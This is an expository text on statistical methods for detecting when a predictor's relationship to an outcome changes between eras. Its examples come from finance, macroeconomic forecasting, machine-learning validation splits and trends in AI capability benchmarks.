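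Dividing the same years into shorter periods doesn't help much. Ten calm years split into 120 months still cover only calm economic conditions, so the results will be similar from month to month for reasons that may not apply in the next crisis.

### The equity premium in two halves

The equity premium is the return on stocks above the return on safe short-term debt. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* tests many of the dozens of predictors that academics have proposed for it, using data to 2020. The paper's web table gives each predictor's coefficient over the whole sample and in each half, and an out-of-sample R². This R² is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to that of the past average, so a negative value means the past average was the better forecast. These are four of the table's 54 rows.

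| Predictor | Whole sample | First half | Second half | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption-wealth ratio (cay) | 0.34 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |
| Investment to capital | −1.56 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Accruals | 5.46 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.68% |
| Cyclical consumption | −1.68 | −1.84 | −1.57 | −1.17% |

The economists Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson proposed cay as a predictor of returns in 2001. It measures how much households consume relative to their wealth and income, on the theory that people spend more freely when they expect high returns. Its coefficient was large and positive in the first half of the sample but slightly negative in the second. The whole-sample coefficient of 0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, doesn't show this change. A forecaster who learned from the early data would have kept relying on the relationship after it disappeared,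 with a squared error 11.57% higher than that of using the past average as the forecast.

Investment to capital compares companies' new investment with their existing capital. Its coefficient kept its sign but shrank by more than half, from −2.17 in the first half to a true value of about −0.93 in the second, and the squared error was 2.26% lower than the benchmark's. A frozen model is worse than ignoring the predictor once β shrinks to less than half of b, so a forecaster who kept using −2.17 in the second half would probably have forecast worse than one who ignored the predictor. The improvement therefore depends on re-estimating the coefficient as new data arrive.

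Accruals, the part of companies' reported earnings that they haven't received in cash, became a stronger predictor. This doesn't harm an old model, which only misses some of the available gain. The accruals result is impressive, but it rests on one observation a year, and in a table this long a few predictors will strengthen by luck. Another predictor, the average correlation between the returns of different stocks, strengthened much more in its quarterly version, from 0.21 to 1.96, with an out-of-sample R² of 1.09%. However, its whole-sample coefficient is only 1.37 standard errors from zero, and Welch and colleagues advise readers to ignore predictors that aren't significant over the whole sample. They also want coefficients that are similar in both halves and a good record that doesn't come from a single year.

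Similar coefficients in both halves don't guarantee that a predictor will forecast well. Cyclical consumption, which measures how far consumption is above its trend, is highly significant and has nearly the same coefficient in both halves, but the past average still forecast better. One possible reason is that the forecasts used coefficients estimated from less data, and the resulting errors can outweigh a small real gain. Coefficients with opposite signs in the two halves are a more reliable warning. They occur in 19 of the 54 rows, and only three of those 19 have a positive out-of-sample R², compared with 13 of the other 35.

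*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) uses data to the end of 2021 and covers 29 variables from 26 papers, plus 17 older ones. More than a third of the 29 no longer had any significance even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A small number still did reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample. These findings are slightly more favourable than those of Welch and Goyal (2008), who concluded in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* that the models then available had mostly predicted poorly for 30 years.

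### Does success in one era predict success in the next?

Stock and Watson tested this with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. They forecast inflation and output growth a year ahead, using the outcome's past values and one predictor at a time. The benchmark used only the past values. They estimated each model on an expanding window and compared its errors with the benchmark's in two periods, 1971 to 1984 and 1985 to 1999.

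For asset prices such as interest rates, stock prices and exchange rates, there were 211 combinations of predictor, country and outcome measure for inflation and another 211 for output.

| Beat the benchmark in | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 6% | 10% |
| 1971–84 only | 18% | 21% |
| 1985–99 only | 29% | 16% |
| Neither | 46% | 53% |

Only about 13 of the 211 inflation forecasts (6%) and 21 of the 211 output forecasts (10%) beat the benchmark in both periods. These shares are close to the 9% and 8% expected if success in the two periods were independent. About a quarter of the inflation forecasts that beat the benchmark in the first period did so again in the second, a lower rate than among those that had failed in the first. For output, the earlier winners did slightly better than the earlier losers. The sizes of the gains were weakly negatively correlated between the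 periods, at −0.22 for inflation and −0.21 for output.

The most prominent predictor that stopped working was the US term spread, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates, which many economists thought predicted growth well. The mean squared error of the forecast that used it was 0.48 times the benchmark's in the first period and 2.51 times the benchmark's in the second.

Luck alone would produce some reversals. To test whether it could explain the ones they found, Stock and Watson fitted a model with constant coefficients to each of 788 combinations of country and variable, then used these models to simulate 5,000 cases in which no relationship changed. They measured how much each forecast's error, relative to the benchmark's, changed between the two periods. The middle half of these changes spanned 0.12 in the simulations and 0.34 in the real data, while the middle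 80% spanned 0.27 in the simulations and 1.00 in the real data. Sampling noise was therefore much too small to explain the reversals.

A significant in-sample relationship also did not make a predictor more likely to beat the benchmark in both periods. Across all types of predictor, standard tests found significant predictive content for inflation in 40% of cases, but only 9% beat the benchmark in both periods for forecasts two quarters ahead.

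These results justify distrust of any single predictor that has worked well in one era, but they don't mean that the predictors contained no information. When Stock and Watson averaged the forecasts from all the predictors, after removing the highest and lowest, the average beat the benchmark for consumer price inflation in 41 of 42 combinations of country, period and forecast horizon. The study also has the limitation described above, because its hundreds of forecasts cover only one transition between eras. The seven countries went through the oil shocks of the 1970s and the lower inflation that followed at about the same time, and a different transition might have disrupted the predictors less.

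### When random splits choose better models

Machine-learning developers usually fit a model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions and decide when to stop training, and measure the final accuracy on a test set. Many assign cases to the three sets at random, so each set mixes cases from different eras.

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) objected to splitting data into training and test sets at random. They reviewed 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models on tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets. They judged that 53 could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to check. They then assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and delivery times, and compared random splits with splits by time. Random splits could give overly optimistic scores and changed the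 ranking of the models. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same benchmark and got a result that seems to contradict this. They still tested on later data and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. The usual time split trains on the oldest part of that data and validates on the most recent. Splitting it randomly instead improved performance on the test set by 2.17% on average across 11 methods, but made the results much less stable, with a standard deviation 154% higher.

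Cai and Ye attribute the improvement to two weaknesses of the usual time split. The first, training lag, arises because the newest data go into the validation set, so the model trains only on older data, which resemble the test period less. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the validation and test sets held fixed, improved performance by 1.62%. The second, validation bias, arises because the validation set is closer in time to the training data than the test set is. Developers therefore choose the version that performs best under a small shift, which may not perform best under a larger one. Changing only the validation set to reduce this mismatch improved performance by 0.59%.

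They then designed a time split that uses the newest data for training and older data for validation, with the validation data about as far in time from the training set as the test period is. This assumes that shifts are of similar size forward and backward in time, much as (b − β)² stays the same when b and β are swapped. This time split did as well as the random split, with an improvement of 2.18%, and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

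Random splits are still unsuitable for detecting decay. In the example with six eras, suppose a developer has data from the first five and will use the model in the sixth. A random split mixes all five eras and gives a coefficient of 0.88. On the validation set the predictor seems to lower the squared error by 0.77, but in era 6 it raises the error by 0.07. A time split trains on eras 1 to 4 and validates on era 5. Its coefficient of 1 raises the error more in era 6, by 0.2, but the validation set shows the same increase, so the developer can see the problem before using the model. Cai and Ye could measure the benefit of random validation only because their test set was always later than the training and validation data. A developer who adopts their method needs to keep such a test set too.

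## Testing whether a change between eras is more than chance

A predictor's estimated coefficient will differ between eras even if the relationship never changed, because each era is a limited and noisy sample. A statistical test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance alone would produce. The right test depends on whether the analyst chose the date of the change before seeing the results, and on whether the analyst cares more about the coefficient or the forecasts.

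### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the best-known test in 1960. It suits a boundary that the analyst fixed beforehand, such as the date of a new law. The analyst fits one regression to both eras together, then a separate regression to each. The separate regressions always fit at least as well, because they have twice as many parameters. The test measures whether they fit better by more than the extra parameters would achieve by chance:

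F = [(S_pooled − S_split) / k] / [S_split / (n − 2k)]

S_pooled is the sum of squared residuals from the single regression, S_split is the total from the two separate ones, k is the number of parameters in each regression and n is the number of observations in both eras together.

Suppose each era has 60 observations, and the regression has an intercept and one slope, so k = 2. The pooled sum is 125 and the split sum is 116. The numerator is 9/2 and the denominator is 116/116, so F = 4.5. If the relationship were constant, F would exceed 3.07 only 5% of the time and 4.5 about 1.3% of the time, so the analyst can reject a constant relationship.

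This doesn't yet show that the predictor's slope changed, because the intercept may have changed instead. The umbrella kiosk might sell ten more umbrellas every day, whatever the weather. Suppose that giving each era its own intercept, with a shared slope, lowers the sum of squared residuals from 125 to 117. Separate slopes then lower it only to 116, so F for the slope alone is 1, below its 5% threshold of 3.92.

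The Chow test also assumes that both eras are equally noisy. Unequal noise distorts the result mainly when the eras differ in length. If the first era has 100 observations with a noise variance of 1 and the second has 20 with a variance of 4, the noise estimate comes mostly from the less noisy era. The test then detects a change about 28% of the time when there is none, instead of the intended 5%. Estimating the noise separately for each era removes most of this error.

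### A date found by searching

An F of 4.5 is much weaker evidence if the analyst picked the date because the data seemed to change there. With 120 observations, and at least 15% of them on each side of the boundary, the analyst has 85 dates to choose from. Even if the relationship is constant, the largest of the 85 F values will exceed 3.07 about a third of the time.

The sup-F test accounts for this search by computing the Chow F for every allowed date and comparing the largest with a higher threshold. Donald Andrews published the thresholds in 1993 and recalculated them in 2003. For two parameters and 15% trimming at each end, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a 5% threshold of 11.72 for k times F, where k is the number of parameters. The threshold for F itself is therefore 5.86, and the 10% threshold is 5.00. An F of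 4.5 is below both, and its p-value is roughly 0.14 instead of the 0.013 given by the ordinary Chow test.

A wider search requires a higher threshold. In F form, the 5% threshold is 5.39 if the analyst excludes a quarter of the data at each end and 6.40 if the analyst excludes only 5%. Some programs report F and others report k times F, so an analyst can easily compare a result with the wrong number. For three parameters at the 1% level, for example, an F of 6.02 and a k times F of 18.07 are the same threshold. Andrews found that his original values for eight parameters were too low, so that a test meant to reject constant relationships 5% of the time rejected them 8.4% of the time.

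An older method, the CUSUM test, keeps a running total of forecast errors. At each date, the analyst fits the regression to the data so far, forecasts the next outcome and adds the error, divided by its expected size, to the total. While the relationship is stable, the total wanders around zero. If the forecasts become half a standard deviation too low on average, 40 of them add about 20 to the total, whereas chance typically moves it by only about √40, or 6. The test rejects stability when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time.

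CUSUM can miss a change in a predictor's coefficient. If a predictor has mean zero and its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.4, the forecasts are too high when the predictor is positive and too low when it is negative, so the errors cancel. A variant that adds up squared errors can detect this, but it also signals a change when the outcome only becomes noisier.

A search for a single break works poorly when a predictor fails and then recovers. Suppose the coefficient is 1 for 40 observations, 0.4 for the next 40 and 1 for the last 40. The best single break improves the fit only a quarter as much as two breaks would. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals, subject to a minimum era length. The analyst can test the hypothesis of no breaks against a given number of breaks,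 or test whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

*Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall, 2018) studies both kinds of test with thresholds from a bootstrap. The bootstrap uses the residuals from the real data to build many artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, and the threshold is based on how large the test statistic becomes in them. The paper's "wild" versions can preserve periods of high and low noise, which the standard thresholds ignore.

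### Comparing forecast errors instead of coefficients

Someone who cares more about forecasts than coefficients is better off testing the forecast errors. The usual method, the Diebold-Mariano test, checks whether the per-period difference between two forecasts' squared errors averages zero, so gains in one era can cancel out losses in another.

Giacomini and Rossi (2010) proposed two tests for this problem in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. Their fluctuation test starts with the same series of differences, such as the benchmark's squared error minus the model's. The analyst chooses a window length, averages the differences within the window and divides by the standard error of that average. The analyst then repeats the calculation, moving the window forward one period at a time, and keeps the result with the largest absolute value. That value must exceed a threshold that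 allows for the number of windows. The threshold is about 2.8 when each window covers half the forecasts, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

For example, suppose a model with the predictor has a squared error that averages 0.5 lower than the benchmark's for 50 forecasts, then 0.5 higher for the next 50, and the differences vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The average difference over all 100 forecasts is zero, so the usual test finds no difference in accuracy. Over the first 50, the average is 0.5 with a standard error of 1/√50, so the statistic is about 3.5, which exceeds the critical value of 2.8.

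A window much longer than the period in which the predictor worked will dilute the result, while a short one gives a noisy average. The R implementation documented in Krueger's manual page, *Fluctuation test*, allows windows from 10% to 90% of the evaluation period. If an analyst tries all of them and reports the best result, the threshold doesn't account for this additional search.

The one-time reversal test is for a single large switch. For each possible date in the middle 70% of the forecasts, the analyst estimates the average difference before that date and the average difference after it, then computes a statistic to test whether both are zero. The threshold for the largest statistic must again allow for the search across dates. If the largest statistic exceeds that threshold, its date is the estimated date of the switch.

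The null hypothesis of both tests is that the two forecasts are equally accurate in every period. A model that beats the benchmark by the same amount throughout can therefore cause a rejection, even though nothing has changed. To test for change, Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend using sup-F or a Bai-Perron test to check whether the average difference in squared errors changes. The null hypothesis then allows one forecast to be better, as long as its advantage is constant. If they find no change, they test whether that constant advantage is zero. Two tests at the 5% level give nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so an analyst who wants 5% overall needs stricter thresholds.

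When the benchmark is the same model without the predictor, researchers often use an adjustment by Todd Clark and Kenneth West. It compensates for the noise that estimating a coefficient adds to forecasts. If the outcome is y, the model forecasts f and the benchmark always forecasts zero, the ordinary difference in squared errors is y² − (y − f)². The adjustment adds f², which leaves 2yf.

In the earlier example with y = βx + noise and f = bx, the mean of the adjusted difference is 2bβ, which is the permutation importance. The mean of the ordinary difference is the gain over the average, which can be negative even when the permutation importance is positive. A significant adjusted result is therefore evidence that the predictor carries information, but the model may still forecast worse than the benchmark.

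### Inflation forecasts and the pound

Rossi gives an example using forecasts of US inflation made two quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. A good forecast's errors should be unpredictable when the forecast is made, so she regressed the errors on a constant and the forecast itself, and tested whether both coefficients were zero. Over the whole sample, the p-values were 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the survey, which gives no sign of a problem.

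But both sets of forecasts had been too low in the 1970s and then too high for decades, and the errors had cancelled out. Repeating the test in rolling windows, with a suitably higher threshold, rejected both. This rolling test, by Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, resembles the fluctuation test but examines one set of forecasts at a time instead of comparing two.

The other example compares interest-rate parity with a random walk, which forecasts no change. Interest-rate parity is the theory that the exchange rate between two currencies should move to offset the difference between their interest rates. For the pound against the dollar, in monthly data from 1973, the mean squared error was 0.0249 for parity and 0.0245 for the random walk, and whole-sample tests found no significant difference. In Rossi's fluctuation test, parity beat the random walk in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Because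 she uses the Clark-West adjustment for such comparisons, this is evidence that interest rates carried information about the exchange rate in the mid-1980s, but weaker evidence that parity's actual forecasts were better.

Martins and Perron reanalyzed the pound data from the 2010 paper. Their tests strongly rejected a constant difference in accuracy between parity and the random walk, so the relative performance did change. But unlike the 2010 paper, they found no part of the sample in which parity was significantly better than the random walk. The evidence that parity's relative accuracy declined is therefore stronger than the evidence that parity was ever a good predictor.

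Their disagreement comes from how to estimate the standard error. Differences in squared errors are often correlated from one period to the next, but Giacomini and Rossi assumed no such correlation in their simulations and applications. In a simulation by Martins and Perron, each difference had a correlation of 0.75 with the one before it. When the standard error was corrected for correlation over only two periods, the tests rejected equal accuracy nearly 70% of the time when it was true. Choosing the length of the correction from the data lowered this to between 5% and 10% for the fluctuation and reversal tests.

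But a reversal also makes neighbouring differences resemble each other, so the correction can count the change as noise. In the example with 50 good and 50 bad forecasts, the statistic was 3.5 with the true standard deviation. Estimating the variance around the average of all 100 forecasts lowers it to 3.2. A standard correction spanning five periods lowers it to about 2.4, which no longer passes the threshold. With a correction spanning nine periods, the expected statistic can't exceed about 2.5, however large the reversal, because the estimated noise grows with the reversal.

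Simulations by Martins and Perron showed the same problem. When the change came a third of the way through the evaluation period and each window covered 70% of that period, the fluctuation test detected at most about 37% of changes and the reversal test at most about 55%. The detection rate of a test for up to five breaks, which estimates the noise after allowing for those breaks, rose quickly toward 100% as the change grew.

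Changes in relative accuracy over time also affect the Diebold-Mariano test. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that under such changes, the standard test's rate of false alarms goes to zero in large samples, so it requires too much evidence to reject equal accuracy. An insignificant average difference is therefore a poor reason to conclude that two forecasts are equally good if their ranking may have changed.

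### How much data a test needs

Many useful predictors have weak relationships with the outcome. Suppose a predictor's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n, so the number of independent observations needed in each era is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 6,300

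where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With monthly data, that is 525 years per era. Larger changes are much easier to detect, and a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 takes only about 185 observations.

With 60 observations per era, the chance of detecting the fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is about 6%, hardly more than the 5% chance of a false alarm, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from a result that is not significant. A significant result would be misleading, because the estimated change would have to be at least 0.36, seven times the true change, and about one in five significant results would show a rise instead of a fall. A confidence interval for the change is more informative. Here, it would extend about 0.36 on either side of the estimate, so readers could see that the data can't distinguish a stable predictor from one that has lost all its predictive power.

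Searching for the date reduces power further. For a single coefficient with 15% trimming, Andrews gives a threshold of 8.68, equivalent to about 2.95 standard errors instead of the 1.96 for a date fixed in advance. By the same formula, the analyst may need up to about 80% more data, so fixing the date in advance helps a lot when there is a good reason to choose it.

Large datasets create the opposite problem, because a bank with millions of loans can detect a change too small to affect any decision. For a frozen model with coefficient b, it is more useful to compare the new estimate with b/2, because the model would do better without the predictor if the true coefficient were below that value. Suppose b = 1 and 50 new cases give an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.14. The estimate is more than four standard errors below 1, so the relationship has almost certainly weakened. But it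 is only 0.7 standard errors below 0.5, so there is little evidence that the predictor now makes the forecasts worse. If the true coefficient is 0.4, the analyst needs about 400 cases for the expected gap between the estimate and 0.5 to reach two standard errors.

### Dependence within eras and slow-moving predictors

The 6,300 observations have to be independent, and consecutive observations often aren't. For a regression slope, the effect depends on r, the product of the predictor's correlation with its own previous value and the noise's correlation with its own previous value. If these correlations are 0.9 and 0.8, r is 0.72. When the correlations shrink by a constant factor with each additional time step, n observations are equivalent to about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones, so 60 are equivalent to about 10. An analyst who treated all 60 as independent would find a significant change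 over 40% of the time even if the coefficient were constant. If either the predictor or the noise is independent over time, r is zero and this problem disappears.

The analyst can use standard errors that allow for correlation between observations, or a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive observations. Neither helps much when the data are equivalent to only 10 independent observations, because the analyst must estimate the strength of the correlation from the same few data. As a rough guide, false alarms remain too frequent until the data exceed the equivalent of about 30 independent observations. Shuffling individual cases between eras, a common way to simulate chance, is invalid here because it destroys the correlation.

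Some economic predictors move very slowly. If a government bond rate has a correlation of 0.99 with its value a month earlier, it takes nearly six years to return halfway to its average after a shock. A ten-year era may therefore consist mostly of one long decline. If the outcome happens to decline in the same years, the regression will show a relationship. If the outcome then rises in the next era while the rate is still falling, the relationship will appear to have reversed.

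Standard break tests also need different thresholds for predictors that return to their average and those that don't, and it can be hard to tell which kind a predictor is. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (Hoga, 2026) develops tests that work for predictors that return to their average either quickly or slowly. For each possible break date, the method compares the coefficients before and after it, and scales the difference by how much the estimates on each side move as data are added. A change at that date doesn't inflate the scale, so the method doesn't lose power the way the fluctuation test does.

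Hoga applied the tests to a model of how much large US banks could lose when the whole financial sector is in distress. Its predictor was the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility that investors expect. A high VIX signalled greater risk throughout the sample, but the strength of the relationship changed. The proofs assume that the predictor eventually returns to its average, so they don't cover one that keeps rising.

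### Many predictors, many tests

An analyst who tests 20 stable predictors at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. The Chow result at the start of this section, with p = 0.013, would not pass even though the analyst had fixed the date.

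Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. An analyst who is screening predictors for closer study may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the predictors it selects. The analyst ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/20. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.013, and the rest are above 0.2. The limits for those four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010, so the method selects the first three predictors. Bonferroni selects only the first.

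The number of tests includes versions that were tried but not reported. An analyst who tried three window lengths, two error measures and four era boundaries for each predictor had 24 chances to find a change in each. Because these versions are closely related, dividing the significance threshold by 24 would be too strict, but leaving it uncorrected would be too lenient. Simulating the whole search on data with no change gives the right threshold. Repeating a test every month on a model in use creates the same problem.

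### Has AI progress sped up?

Forecasts of AI progress often extend a trend line, with a model's release date as the only predictor. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) fitted straight lines to the logarithm of this horizon. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days in the fit to models released since 2019, every 130.8 days in the fit since 2023, and every 88.6 days in the fit since 2024. The choice of trend matters a great deal to a forecaster, because extending these trends by a year multiplies the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17 respectively.

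The falling doubling times suggest that progress accelerated, but they are not a test for a break. Models released since 2024 are in all three fits, so the estimates aren't independent. None of the fits covers only the earlier models, so there is no separate earlier trend to compare with the later one. Even if a single trend with independent noise had held since 2019, the three doubling times would be in falling order a quarter of the time.

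The size of the differences between slopes is better evidence than their order, but the standard errors of those differences must account for the overlap between periods. If one trend holds throughout and the noise is independent and equally variable, the variance of the difference between the slope since 2024 and the slope since 2019 is the variance of the first slope minus that of the second. If the periods were separate, the analyst would add the variances. A Chow test avoids the overlap by comparing releases before and after a date, provided that the analyst had a reason to choose that date beforehand.

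Nested fits also can't distinguish a break from gradual acceleration. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a smooth upward curve such as a parabola, a line fitted to evenly spaced releases has the curve's slope at the middle of the period. Each later start date moves the middle forward and shortens the doubling time, even without a break. The line fitted to y = x² in an earlier section shows the same effect. This ambiguity is unavoidable when the predictor is time, because the old and new eras share no dates.

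The standard sup-F thresholds do not apply to release date, which is also the extreme case of a slow-moving predictor because it only rises. An analyst could instead simulate horizons from a single straight line at the actual release dates, with realistic noise, and search each simulated series for its best break. The F from the real data would need to exceed 95% of the simulated ones.

Changes in measurement can also look like a break. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the roughly eight doublings in two years that the fastest trend implies. A more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). If the trend appeared to flatten above that level, a shortage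 of long tasks could be the cause.

Epoch AI, a research institute, comes closer to a test for a break. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, puts a break in April 2024. After that, the best score grew by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. This claim is much easier to check than three overlapping trends because it compares growth before and after a specific date.

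If April 2024 was chosen because it fitted best, the test for a change at that date needs a significance threshold that accounts for the search over dates. Neighbouring errors are also not independent, because the series tracks the best score so far, and one unusually strong model keeps it high until another beats it. Epoch AI's later analysis (September 2026), with data to the start of that month, estimates a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gradual acceleration would have made the newer trend steeper, so this is slight evidence for a one-time change, although the two periods overlap heavily.

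## Telling a predictor that faded from one that never worked

When a predictor does worse in a later period than in the one where an analyst found it, the relationship may have weakened, or the first result may have been partly luck. The distinction matters because refitting can't fix a predictor that never worked, and finding one such predictor is a reason to distrust the others from the same search.

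### How selection imitates decay

Suppose an analyst tries many predictors that each have a true correlation of 0.05 with the outcome. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and the analyst keeps only the predictors whose estimate exceeds 0.10. About 16% pass, all because error raised their estimate by more than 0.05, and their estimates average about 0.126. In the next era, errors raise the estimates only half the time, so the same predictors average about 0.05. They seem to have lost 60% of their strength, although their true correlations have not changed.

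For normally distributed errors, the average of the kept estimates is

ρ + s · φ(z) / [1 − Φ(z)], with z = (c − ρ)/s

where ρ is the true correlation, s the standard error, c the cutoff, φ the normal density and Φ the normal cumulative probability. In the example z is 1, so the average is 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.525. The table keeps the same cutoff and standard error and varies the true correlation.

| True correlation | Share kept | Average kept estimate | Apparent fall in the next era |
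|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.119 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.126 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.140 | 29% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 0.164 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 0.203 | 1% |

Selecting predictors with a significance test barely affects the estimates for strong ones, which would have passed anyway. Weak and worthless predictors that pass have similar average estimates, 0.126 and 0.119. If an analyst tests 100 worthless predictors at the 5% level, about five will pass, and all five will seem to have stopped working in the next era.

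The tests in the previous section don't solve this problem, because they assume that nobody chose the predictor for its good results in the first era. Averaging over more predictors makes the false evidence of decline stronger. If 100 independent predictors passed the cutoff and each had a true correlation of 0.05, their average fall of 0.076 would be about 14 standard errors from zero, and the analyst would be almost certain that the predictors had weakened even though their true correlations hadn't changed.

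### McLean and Pontiff's three eras

Comparing two eras can't separate luck from real change, because either can make the later result worse. Finance studies allow a third era, because years usually pass between the end of a study's data and its publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this delay to examine 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they measured the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

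| Era | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| End of sample to publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier average, so they differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages, which are 31% and 55%.

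The researchers chose their predictors using the original sample, so the middle era, between the end of that sample and publication, is free of that selection. Most investors also hadn't yet read the papers. If a predictor's original return was pure luck, it should vanish in the middle era, and if publication caused the whole decline, the return shouldn't fall until after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline in the middle era as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some traders may have learned of the predictors from drafts or found them independently. They attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who traded on the published findings, and regard this as a lower limit on the effect of such trading.

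The second limit holds only if nothing else changed. The middle era follows the original sample, and the era after publication follows both, so anything that gradually made all predictors less profitable, such as cheaper trading, would produce the same pattern. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing predictors with one another within the same month. The falls became 31% and 53%, which reduces the part attributed to publication from 32 to about 22 percentage points. This check is imperfect too, because some predictors in the comparison were still in their original samples, where selection inflated their returns.

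The middle era is also too short to judge any single predictor. The average predictor has a monthly return of 0.582% and a t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, of 3.55. For such a predictor, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points over 323 months but 0.39 over 56 months, more than twice the average fall of 0.15 points. Even if its return disappeared after publication, the difference between the original sample and the 156 months after publication would be only about two standard errors. The design can therefore show that predictors faded on average, but not which ones.

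The estimates also changed a lot as the study developed. In a May 2013 draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two falls at about 10% and 35%, and the 10% fall was not statistically different from zero.

### How much of the decline is selection?

In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and disagreed with some critics of finance research who thought that most published predictors had never worked. They start by assuming that a predictor earns nothing beyond the reward for its exposure to the overall market, then update that assumption using the data. The result is always between zero and the original study's estimate, so they expect a smaller return after publication even if the predictor is real and nothing has changed.

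A simple version of this method, called shrinkage, multiplies the original estimate by τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of all candidate predictors' true effects, which average zero, and s is the standard error of the estimate. If τ and s are equal, the best forecast for the next era is half the original estimate. Jensen and colleagues' full model also uses the results of similar predictors, so it shrinks a successful predictor's estimate less if other measures of the same idea also succeeded.

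They found that predictors with higher original returns tended to have higher later returns, which would not happen if the original differences were all luck. But the decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, so they allow that trading or data mining may have caused some additional decay. They cite an estimate by Chen and Zimmermann, who corrected for selection with a related method and found that average US returns fell by 12% after publication. On that estimate, selection explains a much smaller drop than the 26% upper limit.

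The number of predictors that worked in the first place depends partly on how "worked" is defined. In US data, Jensen and colleagues found a significant average return for 61% of the predictors that had been significant in the original studies, and for 82% when they adjusted the return for exposure to the overall market. So a predictor can appear to have failed because the later test measured something different from what the original study claimed.

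Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Jacobs and Müller, who found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors may have used the predictors mainly to trade US stocks. But selection could also explain the result, because researchers chose most of these predictors using US data, which would inflate the original US returns and leave foreign returns unaffected.

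### What happened to predictors nobody published

If publication causes predictors to fade, similar predictors that nobody published should fade less. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this using about 29,000 computer-generated ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them. For each of about 200 published predictors, it selected the ratios with a t-statistic above 2 in the years the original study covered. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mechanically chosen ratios kept 51%.

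The similarity is some evidence against the view that publication caused most of the decline. Some of the ratios closely resembled published predictors, so traders who had read the papers might have affected both. But the results hardly changed when Chen and colleagues removed ratios whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with those of the matching published predictor.

To measure the effect of luck alone, they repeated the exercise with portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols. The portfolios with a t-statistic above 2 had later returns of about zero. There were only 3,160 ticker portfolios, far fewer than the accounting ratios, yet a much larger share of their apparent successes was false. With a fixed cutoff, the expected fall depends on how common real predictors are among the candidates and how strong they are, not on the number of candidates. The number does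 matter if the analyst keeps only the best result. The best of ten worthless predictors averages about 1.5 standard errors above zero, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

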